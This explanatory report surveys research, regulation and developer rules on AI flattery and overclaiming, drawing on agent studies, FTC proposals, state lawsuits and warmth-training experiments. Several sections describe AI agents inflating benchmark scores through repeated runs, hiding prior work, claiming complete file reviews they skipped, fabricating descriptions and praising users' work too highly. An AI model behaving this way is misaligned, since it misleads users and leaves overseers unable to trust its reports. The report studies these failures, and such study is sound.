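| GPT-5.6 Sol | An inflated score, with no mention of the repeated runs | 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently from existing methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | An improvement, with the repeated runs mentioned in passing and only for some measures | No meaningful improvement |
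| GPT-6 Astra | No mention of SDPO or of building on earlier work | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One change presented as the main novelty | The change contributed little to the score |

The agents' records make the inflated scores hard to excuse. Both Sol and Fable 5 recognised that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores, but went ahead with them anyway. Fable 5 described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Astra had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given.

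Sol and Fable 5 also oversold their originality. They described their techniques in detail, although the techniques did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye do not call these passages directly untrue, but the write-ups misled by leaving things out, as the dance studio did in the case before Judge Pierce.

The 15% and 2% come from one research problem, so they are weak evidence of how well agents do research in general. The misreporting is better documented, because Epoch could compare each write-up with the experiments behind it. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

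### Models as judges of their own work

An agent may also sincerely overrate its work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when judged by the standards for human work. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

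An agent with that preference might call a mediocre analysis excellent without contradicting anything it had noticed. It might prefer its own work because it recognises it, or simply because it has the same idea of quality when judging as when writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the developer's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards), reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This points to the first explanation. In either case, it is doubtful that a second copy of the same model is a good choice for checking the agent's work.

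### How often reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported, so some of these claims may still have been true.

The researchers separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, so the sample excludes errors that users didn't catch. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. Resolving such a problem took 4.3 more user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

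Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a test that is easier to verify. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain what the review had covered. All the files would fit in each model's working memory. They then checked the agent's log to see which files it had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. They had also planted defects for the agents to find.

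| Outcome | Share of 1,140 reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. So false claims to have read everything don't explain why agents miss defects. They matter because a user who believes them has less reason to look again and doesn't know to ask the agent to read the skipped files.

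An agent that doesn't mention a gap in its work can mislead the user as much as one that makes a false claim. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but it didn't mention the gap in another 54. Claude Opus 5 had no such omissions, but it made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Counting only false claims makes Grok look far more honest. When omissions are included, Grok misled the user in 76% of its incomplete reviews and Opus 5 in 59%, the lowest rate of any model.

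These rates are probably higher than those in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues used only five kinds of review and made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

### Measurements by developers

Anthropic reports far lower figures. It used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what the model had done. On tasks common to all the compared models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6. More recent models had rates between 0.16% and 0.30%, and the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.18%.

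That does not conflict with the 37% from real coding sessions, because Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, while Yang, He and colleagues counted any report with at least one claim that went beyond the evidence. Anthropic also counted every training episode, including many in which the model presumably finished the job and had no failure to misreport. The trend between model generations is more informative than the level. In a separate audit, with about 4,100 simulated sessions for each model, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed less often than earlier models that it had completed a task.

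In its earlier card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described a more direct test of how models report failure. It gave models records of coding jobs that had gone wrong, for example because tests had failed or a requested feature was missing, and asked for a summary. Some requests began with "Looks like you did a great job!" Anthropic deliberately picked records in which an earlier model had misled the user, so they were likely to elicit misleading summaries. Older Claude models failed to disclose the problems more than half the time. Opus 4.8 left them out much less often, and Mythos 5 left them out slightly more often than Opus 4.8 but far less often than the other models.

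Progress has not been uniform. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when an operator instructed it to and the harm seemed low. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags covered misbehaviour in general, so the improvement in honest reporting could be larger or smaller.

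A system card is also a company's report on its own work. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the September assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary", though it objected to some omissions. Because Mythos 5 is itself a Claude model, its praise is not much of an independent check on a document about Claude.

### Why agents overclaim

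Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to succeed. As a made-up example, suppose an honest report of a half-finished job earns a reward of 0.3, while a false claim of completion earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it. The false claim earns more on average if the grader catches it less than 70% of the time. Training can amplify this advantage, as it does a small preference for flattery.

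A grader can easily catch a false claim that a program works by running the program. An agent's claim to have read a hundred files is harder to check because the grader has to search the log, and a grader that sees only the final report can't check it. OpenAI blamed this kind of grading when o3, one of its earlier models, claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. The company responded by adding impossible tasks to its training and rewarding admissions of failure.

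The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that change, still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' test. This doesn't prove that the remedy failed, because an agent may have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped partway through a tedious one.

Graders do not always reward persuasive language. Yang, He and colleagues cite tests in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of the time against a GPT-4 model. But they also cite a model trained to predict the output of software tools, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, although its predictions became no more accurate.

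Smyth and colleagues offer another explanation, in which no grader rewards a false report. If the training tasks are easy enough, the agent always does the work it reports, and training can't distinguish an agent that aims to finish from one that aims to say it has finished. The two behave differently only when the work becomes long or dull. The study tested neither explanation. Anthropic's classifier found some false reports during training, so at least for Claude, the two aims already led to different behavior at that stage. Anthropic's figures don't show how often those reports earned a reward.

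### Telling an error from a misreport

The agent that tried to repair the database may simply have been wrong. It found the fault in its routine only after the user complained. Its mistake was to sound certain in the report, when "this should create the tables, but restart the server to check" would have been accurate.

A false claim to have read every file is harder to excuse, because the agent's log already contained evidence against it when the agent wrote the report. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming by this kind of contradiction so that they would not have to guess at intent. Their definition establishes that the model had the evidence available, but not that it took the evidence into account. An agent can lose track of what it did during a long job, or pass on a false claim from a subagent, another agent to which it delegated part of the work. Anthropic has acknowledged that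 Opus 5 sometimes passes on such claims without checking them.

The direction of the mistakes would help separate these cases. An agent that merely lost track should sometimes say it had skipped a file it had read. Smyth and colleagues put all reviews that covered every file into one category, so their results can't show how often agents understate their work.

A model's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence. In Epoch's test, the agents recognised that their repeated runs would inflate the scores, so ignorance does not explain the write-ups. Even so, Owen and Bye leave open how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

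When a model doesn't write down its reasoning, researchers can look at its internal activity. Anthropic replaced an image with an empty placeholder and asked Mythos 5 about the image, which Mythos 5 then described in detail. A tool that translates internal activity into short phrases repeatedly described the model as fabricating. This suggests that the model wasn't just making an honest mistake, but Anthropic warns that the tool's phrases can be made up, and that they show what the model associates with a situation, not necessarily what it is reasoning about.

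The distinction matters most to developers, who need better graders if training rewards false reports and more careful agents if the reports are honest mistakes. Users are misled either way, and they can have a report checked without knowing why it is false. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's log. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers designed the detector around their own classification of false claims and also labelled the test reports, so it may score lower if other people label the reports.

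## Consumer law applied to flattering output: the FTC proposal and the states

A company's claims about its AI assistant, such as "like an expert in your pocket", are different from the claims the assistant makes to users, such as "this is a brilliant essay". Regulators have long experience with company claims. The FTC has brought cases over a chatbot that could supposedly replace a lawyer, a tool for detecting AI-written text and a weapons scanner. The campaign groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that in each case the agency objected to what the company had told customers the product could do. In 2026 a court in Delaware likewise ruled that false claims about an AI's capabilities were not mere hype.

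Anyone can check such claims by testing the product. It is less clear what the law can do when an assistant works roughly as advertised but tells a user that her weak business plan is excellent. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory for judging what an AI tells users by what companies say about their AI.

### The FTC's theory

The FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025 as part of a campaign against state AI laws, and wanted it to address laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The proposal is therefore mostly about politics. The FTC worries about companies that slant answers for ideological reasons, and about a Colorado law that it thinks could push them to do so to avoid liability for discrimination.

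The reasoning has four steps, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary:

1. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give accurate, objective and useful answers.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect the systems to pursue those aims.
3. A company that intentionally designs its system to pursue a different aim, and doesn't disclose it, may be deceiving them.
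4. The company can avoid this by disclosing the other aim prominently enough to change what customers expect.

The policy group TechFreedom (2026) notes that the FTC regards truth and accuracy as implicit objectives of many requests. The agency would generally not object to hallucinations, which are false statements caused by the limits of the technology. But a company's motive for steering its model makes no difference, and a disclosure in the terms of service is not enough. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that the company would have to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones customers asked for or would expect.

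The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. The register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would not be binding law. It would explain how the FTC interprets the statute, and a court could interpret it differently.

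### Do slogans promise anything?

Sayyed (2026), a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, disputes the first step of the FTC's argument. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, he accepts that consumer law covers AI, that motive is irrelevant and that buried disclaimers don't work. He objects that the FTC collected marketing lines from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and inferred from them that the whole industry had promised "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

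Sayyed argues that many of those lines are puffery under the FTC's own 1983 Deception Statement. His examples include "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". If the FTC believes that people take such slogans as a promise of undistorted answers, he wants it to produce evidence for each company separately, such as surveys or tests in which people see an advertisement and explain what they took it to mean.

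The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a similar point about xAI, which calls its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". ICLE thinks that, without a more specific assurance, the phrase resembles puffery and a court might not consider it material.

Sayyed is right that the FTC has little evidence. Its main figure is that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. He replies that this may show people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train the models. The figure is somewhat relevant to what the AI tells users, because people who check so little are not treating a chatbot the way Judge Learned Hand expected buyers to treat a salesman. Still, someone may accept a chatbot's date for a battle but not its opinion of her poem.

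His argument also has a limit. Tushnet's evidence on "green" and "eco-friendly" showed that vague words can leave people with specific beliefs, so nobody can tell from the wording alone that "like an expert" conveys nothing. In the pizza case, specific ads about dough gave a vague slogan a definite meaning. Here, a vague slogan could make a specific claim more credible. If a company describes its assistant as an expert, a user has more reason to believe the assistant when it calls her essay brilliant. A court could excuse the slogan and still count it among the reasons her belief was reasonable.

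Sayyed also reminds the FTC that it usually hesitates to bring cases over products that are cheap, often used and easy to judge. He thinks many AI services fit that description, although he concedes that some outputs are harder to evaluate. Praise of a user's own work is among the hardest outputs to evaluate.

### Would the theory cover training for approval?

The FTC's proposal does not mention sycophancy or the pursuit of engagement, so applying it to flattery is an inference. *Designed to Agree*, a Stanford Law School post about sycophancy and legal advice, draws that inference and labels it as such. It argues that keeping users engaged is not the objective a user asked for. It adds that the FTC would still have to prove that a statement or omission was misleading, judged by a reasonable consumer's expectations, and that it was material.

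The FTC's wording, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), refers to output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives". When a student asks an AI assistant whether her essay is ready to submit, her stated objective is a judgment of the essay. If the developer has trained the assistant partly on thumbs-up clicks, and this makes it call an average essay "brilliant", the answer serves a different objective. The student doesn't know about the clicks, and she may submit an essay she would otherwise have revised.

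This seems to fit the theory at least as well as the FTC's political examples do. There are two difficulties, however.

One question is whether the company steered the model at all. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC is concerned with companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives". OpenAI added its thumbs-up reward on purpose, but it did not want the excessive praise that followed. It could argue that the praise was a limitation of the technology, like a hallucination. That argument has been harder to make since May 2025, when OpenAI published an account of how such rewards can encourage flattery, because developers who use the same kind of reward now know the risk.

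The other difficulty is what users expect. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect them to. People presumably expect an assistant to be polite, and many would not be surprised that a company uses their ratings. They may be more surprised that the ratings can change what the assistant says about the quality of their work. Nobody has offered survey evidence on that point, which is the kind of evidence Sayyed wants.

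Another of Sayyed's criticisms supports covering flattery, though he doesn't apply it that way. He complains that the FTC's examples all concern left-wing aims, while the agency exempts safety-based refusals to answer. In his view, a rule against undisclosed steering must cover every undisclosed aim, unless there is evidence that consumers expect some aims and not others. The FTC would then also have to examine the aim of winning users' approval. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), which wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal, calls it naive to assume that developers mainly want to give consumers the best and most accurate outputs.

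The comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF notes that after one update, Grok heaped unrealistic praise on Elon Musk, whose company makes it. The groups consider this "directly on point" and complain that the FTC never investigated. But users can discount praise of Musk more easily than praise of their own essays, because they can see whose chatbot it is.

### The attorneys general's letter

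On 9 December 2025, two days before Trump signed his order, 42 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about sycophantic and "delusional" outputs. They said these outputs were endangering the public and might break state law (Attorneys General, 2025). They cited reports linking chatbots to suicides, a murder and hospital stays for psychosis. Much of the letter concerns children.

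They defined sycophancy as occurring when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". It may do this by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers, for instance with overly flattering or agreeable replies. Taken literally, "single-mindedly" would exclude almost every commercial model, since developers also reward correct and safe answers. The definition of delusional output is much wider and covers anything false or likely to mislead, such as a wrong date or an agent's false report that all tests pass.

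The attorneys general called both kinds of output "dark patterns". The term usually refers to designs that manipulate people, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The term fits badly with their own definition, which describes harmful replies that arise "in ways that were not intended". It would fit better if a company knew that a reward produced flattery and kept the reward because users came back more often.

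The attorneys general also oversimplified the cause. They wrote that RLHF is known to encourage outputs that match users' beliefs over truthful ones, and cited Sharma and colleagues, whose results were more mixed. The attorneys general had better support for their warning against giving thumbs-up data too much influence, which is close to OpenAI's own explanation of its 2025 mistake.

The letter contains sixteen demands, and the companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. Those most relevant to flattery ask companies to:

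- test models for harmful sycophantic output before release, and publish the results before launch
- train the people who rate answers in the company's policy on sycophancy
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type
- separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue
- name the executives responsible
- admit independent auditors
- notify users who may have received harmful sycophantic replies
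- recall a product if they cannot stem the dangerous output

Many of these demands closely follow the list in Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025), published five weeks earlier, and the demand about revenue is identical. But the attorneys general left out Georgetown's suggestion that companies audit their training data to see whether it rewards agreement or flattery. Given what researchers have learned about training, that audit might do more than a permanent warning, since the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had at most a small effect on people's judgment.

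Notifying users about ordinary flattery would be hard. A company could identify people whose chatbot had encouraged a delusion, but millions may have heard that an average draft was strong.

In the letter, the attorneys general warn only that the companies may be breaking the law. They also demand changes to what models say, which is the kind of state pressure Trump's order was meant to discourage. But a model that flatters less will usually be more accurate, so the FTC could hardly claim that this change suppresses accuracy.

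### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida, which signed the letter, has since sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses them of breaking the state's deceptive-practices law and creating a public nuisance. All the claims are under state law, so the case will not decide whether the FTC's theory is right.

Much of Florida's complaint is about what OpenAI says about ChatGPT. The state alleges that the company marketed it as trustworthy, reliable and safe when it was not. The complaint describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and posts that promote it for managing health. It quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

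OpenAI could answer that such lines are puffery, and it would have some support from Florida's courts, which excused MDVIP's promise of "exceptional doctors". But "Ph.D. level" is more definite than "exceptional". Researchers regularly test models on questions written for people with doctorates, so a court might treat the phrase as a checkable claim.

Florida argues that ChatGPT is unreliable by citing a study that found errors in about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. The figure covers several companies' assistants and doesn't measure flattery, which an assistant could engage in even if all its answers about the news were accurate.

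Florida comes closer to a claim about validating users when it describes ChatGPT's memory. It alleges that the feature let ChatGPT reinforce whatever users had told it, which drew them into longer use. OpenAI has acknowledged only that memory made sycophancy worse in individual cases. To prove its allegation, Florida would have to compare conversations with and without memory, and OpenAI has the data needed to do that.

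### Nippon Life's suit

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois, an insurer is suing over what ChatGPT wrote for a user. Stanford Law School recounts the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability dispute with Nippon in January 2024, and the court closed the case for good. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement. He refused, explaining that she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said yes. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. Dozens of filings followed across two lawsuits.

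If the account is accurate, the chatbot's validation was plainly material, because Dela Torre acted on it at once. But Nippon is an awkward plaintiff for consumer law. It is suing because it had to respond to what Dela Torre did next, whereas in the dance cases the flattered pupils themselves sued. Nippon's claim rests on the Illinois ban on practising law without a licence. According to the Stanford post, drafting a court motion would break that ban with or without flattery, so Nippon could win without any finding about sycophancy.

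The insurer also alleges that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep users talking so that the company could collect training data. OpenAI did track how often users returned and reward answers they liked, but neither fact shows that these rewards produced this reply. ChatGPT might instead have misread the letter.

The Stanford post suggests a way to tell the difference. A tester gives the system the same letter twice, once with a hint that the user hopes the lawyer is wrong and once without. If the conclusion changes, the user's wishes have influenced it. The tester then changes a fact that ought to matter, such as whether she signed the release, and checks that the answer changes as it should. A system that always disagreed with users would fail too. Such a test could show that ChatGPT tends to adjust its conclusions to users' wishes, though not that it did so for Dela Torre.

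Nippon wants the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The Stanford author doubts a judge could write such an order well, because it would have to define which answers the system must refuse and how to measure compliance. An order against flattery would be even harder to write, because whether praise is excessive depends on both the work and the person.

### Disclaimers

AI companies already have a defence in their disclaimers, several of which ICLE lists. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", Anthropic's terms warn of "material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate", and Grok's terms tell users to do their own research. ICLE concludes that no reasonable consumer would expect perfect accuracy from these products, and that broad slogans are unlikely to outweigh such specific warnings.

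Such warnings are a better answer to complaints about ordinary mistakes than to complaints about flattery, since a user who reads them still expects errors to be random, not flattering. The FTC and Sayyed also reject disclaimers hidden in terms of service, where most of ICLE's examples come from.

A company could post a more specific disclosure above the chat box, such as "We train this assistant partly on users' ratings, which can make it praise your work too highly." Under the FTC's theory, that might be enough to prevent deception, but it might do little for users if they react as people did in the experiment with warnings. A disclosure can satisfy the law by changing what a reasonable person is supposed to expect, even if it doesn't change what people believe.

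Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that the government can't force companies to make the disclosures the FTC has in mind. American law generally allows the government to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". A company that had to disclose its "ideological objectives" would have to present the government's view of it as true. Requiring a company to say that it trains on users' ratings seems much more likely to be lawful, because that is a fact about the product.

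The groups would prefer other kinds of transparency, such as requiring companies to publish their system prompts. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of these prompts. Publishing a prompt would reveal any instruction to flatter users but not a tendency to flatter learned in preference training, and most of the evidence points to training as the source of flattery.

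### Free speech

The First Amendment gives false advertising little protection, and ICLE and the campaign groups agree that the FTC may act against companies that misdescribe their AI. But they argue that the AI's answers get much more protection. Developers choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, which the groups compare to an editor's choices. Both comments rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as expression. ICLE also cites a decision that Google's search rankings are protected opinions, and another in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about winning a medal.

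The campaign groups compare the policy to an agency telling newspaper editors to put accuracy ahead of their undisclosed political aims or print a permanent disclaimer. Nobody, they argue, would call that consumer protection. The comparison is strong for political answers but weaker for flattery, because a newspaper prints the same words for everyone and does not assess its readers' work. An assistant that assesses one person's work in private is more like a teacher or an adviser.

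That distinction may not help regulators much. Sayyed points to *Chiles v. Salazar*, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about talk therapy. Under that decision, even rules for licensed professionals in private sessions face rigorous scrutiny if they favour one viewpoint. A ban on excessive praise might count as such a rule, since it would punish favourable opinions but not harsh ones. Regulators could more easily defend a rule that an assistant's verdict must not depend on what the user hopes to hear, because that rule would apply equally to praise and criticism.

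Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's words are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company whose chatbot he had been talking to. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, however. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Sayyed, who is more cautious on this point than the other commenters, says that protection for training choices depends on the application and notes that members of the Supreme Court have called the question open.

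Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, the law may still allow some claims over them. A court let Audrey Vokes sue over her dance teachers' compliments, which were also speech. ICLE accepts that governments may punish fraud committed through speech, but stresses that fraud requires more than a false statement. The government would usually have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading and meant the listener to rely on it, which raises the problem of intent again for a chatbot's compliment. A claim about the company's advertising avoids this problem because, under the FTC's rules, a company can deceive people without meaning to.

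### Opinion and puffery

Sayyed's other main objection is that much of what people ask a chatbot has no single accurate answer. The FTC itself describes people using AI for relationships, personal development and spirituality. Someone who asks for advice about her marriage could get many defensible replies, and the agency cannot prove that one of them is best. He adds that the 1983 statement generally exempts subjective claims and "correctly stated" opinions. He would limit the theory to things somebody can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

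With that limit, the theory could cover an agent that claims to have read files it skipped, but not an assistant that calls every essay brilliant. It would draw the same line as puffery law, and SyPr found the most excess praise in statements that the law would not cover.

The words "correctly stated" offer a way round this. Suppose an assistant gives an essay 5 out of 10 when the user says a stranger wrote it, and 9 out of 10 when she says it is her own. At least one of these marks does not reflect the essay alone, whatever the essay deserves. Sharma and colleagues found this kind of shift in the models they tested in 2023. The right mark may be a matter of opinion, but whether the mark depends on who the user says wrote the essay is a fact that anyone with access to the system can check.

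This argument suits a regulator, who can run thousands of paired requests, better than a single user, who has only the answer she received.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's praise of a user is puffery. Someone who is told that her average essay is brilliant seldom loses enough to justify a lawsuit, and the people who have sued so far have alleged much more serious harm than misplaced confidence. Puffery would also be an awkward defence for a company that sells its assistant as an expert, because the company would have to argue that sensible users ignore the assistant's opinion of their work.

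## Keeping warmth without flattery: developers' rules and tests

Developers can reduce flattery by writing rules for their models, training on them and testing the results, without waiting for a court to decide what "brilliant" means. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and describes it in *Claude's new constitution* as a document that both expresses and shapes what Claude is. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

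### Two rulebooks

Anthropic doesn't allow Claude to tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as telling a friend that you love a present you dislike. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that he follows a similar code but accepts that many good people are more relaxed about white lies.

Anthropic's constitution also says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to stress and put bad news kindly, but it may not use true statements or selective emphasis to create a false impression, which was Judge Pierce's concern in *Vokes*.

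In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says the assistant may sympathise with the reasons for a user's opinion, but the facts in its answer should stay the same however she phrases the question. When she asks for a critique, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" rather than simply praise her work.

OpenAI's rule about wording is easier to test, because anyone can send two versions of the same question and compare the answers. But a model that called every essay brilliant, whoever wrote it, would pass that test and still go against both Anthropic's rule about false impressions and OpenAI's own advice on critiques.

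The companies also differ on whether a user can turn honesty off. OpenAI made its rule against lying a default that users can override, so a nervous poet could ask the assistant to call her poem wonderful, and it could comply. Anthropic's rules allow something similar because they cover only sincere statements and exempt "performative" ones, such as playing a character at the user's request. In both cases, the poet knows the praise may not be sincere because she asked for it.

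OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec asked for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging". Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. It tells Claude not to flatter users or try to make them dependent. That instruction governs the model and doesn't stop a company's staff from choosing between model versions by counting return visits. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though its written rules already discouraged sycophancy.

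### A ban on opening with praise

Developers also write much narrower rules. By 2024, Claude's system prompt included an instruction to avoid obsequious filler at the start of an answer, according to Hackaday's *All System Prompts for Anthropic's Claude Revealed* (2024). The 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 had a new, more explicit version of this rule, as O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* points out. It instructed Claude never to begin by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent" or anything else positive.

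A developer can check compliance with a rule like this by searching the first sentence of each reply. Under the rule, users also have no reason to read a missing compliment as criticism.

But "Great question!" is mostly harmless enthusiasm, and the rule doesn't cover praise that matters more. Claude could follow it and still call an average essay brilliant in the third sentence, or advise a novelist to send out a weak manuscript without using any flattering adjectives. The rule can also prevent an honest answer. If a doctoral student asks whether her research question is good, "It's a good question" may be what she needs to hear first.

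Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that the company also told Claude Opus 4.1, in its August 2025 prompt, to evaluate ideas critically instead of automatically praising them, and to give honest feedback even when it might be unwelcome. In the same prompt, Anthropic asked for a "natural, warm, and empathetic" tone in casual or emotional conversations, so it was trying to make the model's judgments less flattering while keeping its warmth.

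The prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which followed that autumn, kept the request for warmth but dropped the ban on opening praise and both instructions about criticism. O'Reilly's likely explanation, based on earlier changes, is that developers use the prompt to patch faults in a finished model, then remove the patch once they have trained the next model to avoid them. For example, Claude 3.7 needed special instructions for puzzles such as counting the Rs in "strawberry", but Claude 4 did not.

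If that is what happened to the praise rule, the training did not remove all the flattery, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found excess praise in 12% of replies from the later Sonnet 4.6. The prompts apply only to Claude's website and apps, so companies that build products on Claude have to write their own rules.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

Developers who ask for warmth and honesty in the same prompt assume that they can change a model's tone without changing what it tells people. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute tested that assumption in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

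Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, telling it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and two sizes of Llama on the warmer replies.

The researchers checked that the models had become warmer by measuring how much more likely each reply was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

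The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The researchers also altered some questions by adding a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship to the model or what was at stake. They altered others by adding a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

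| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference by themselves, so the effect of emotion came mainly from sadness. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The paper's summary says errors rose by 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

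Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers ran a control. They trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. In the 2025 version, the researchers had run this control on only two models.

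The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points. A developer who ran only the standard tests could easily have missed the increase in errors.

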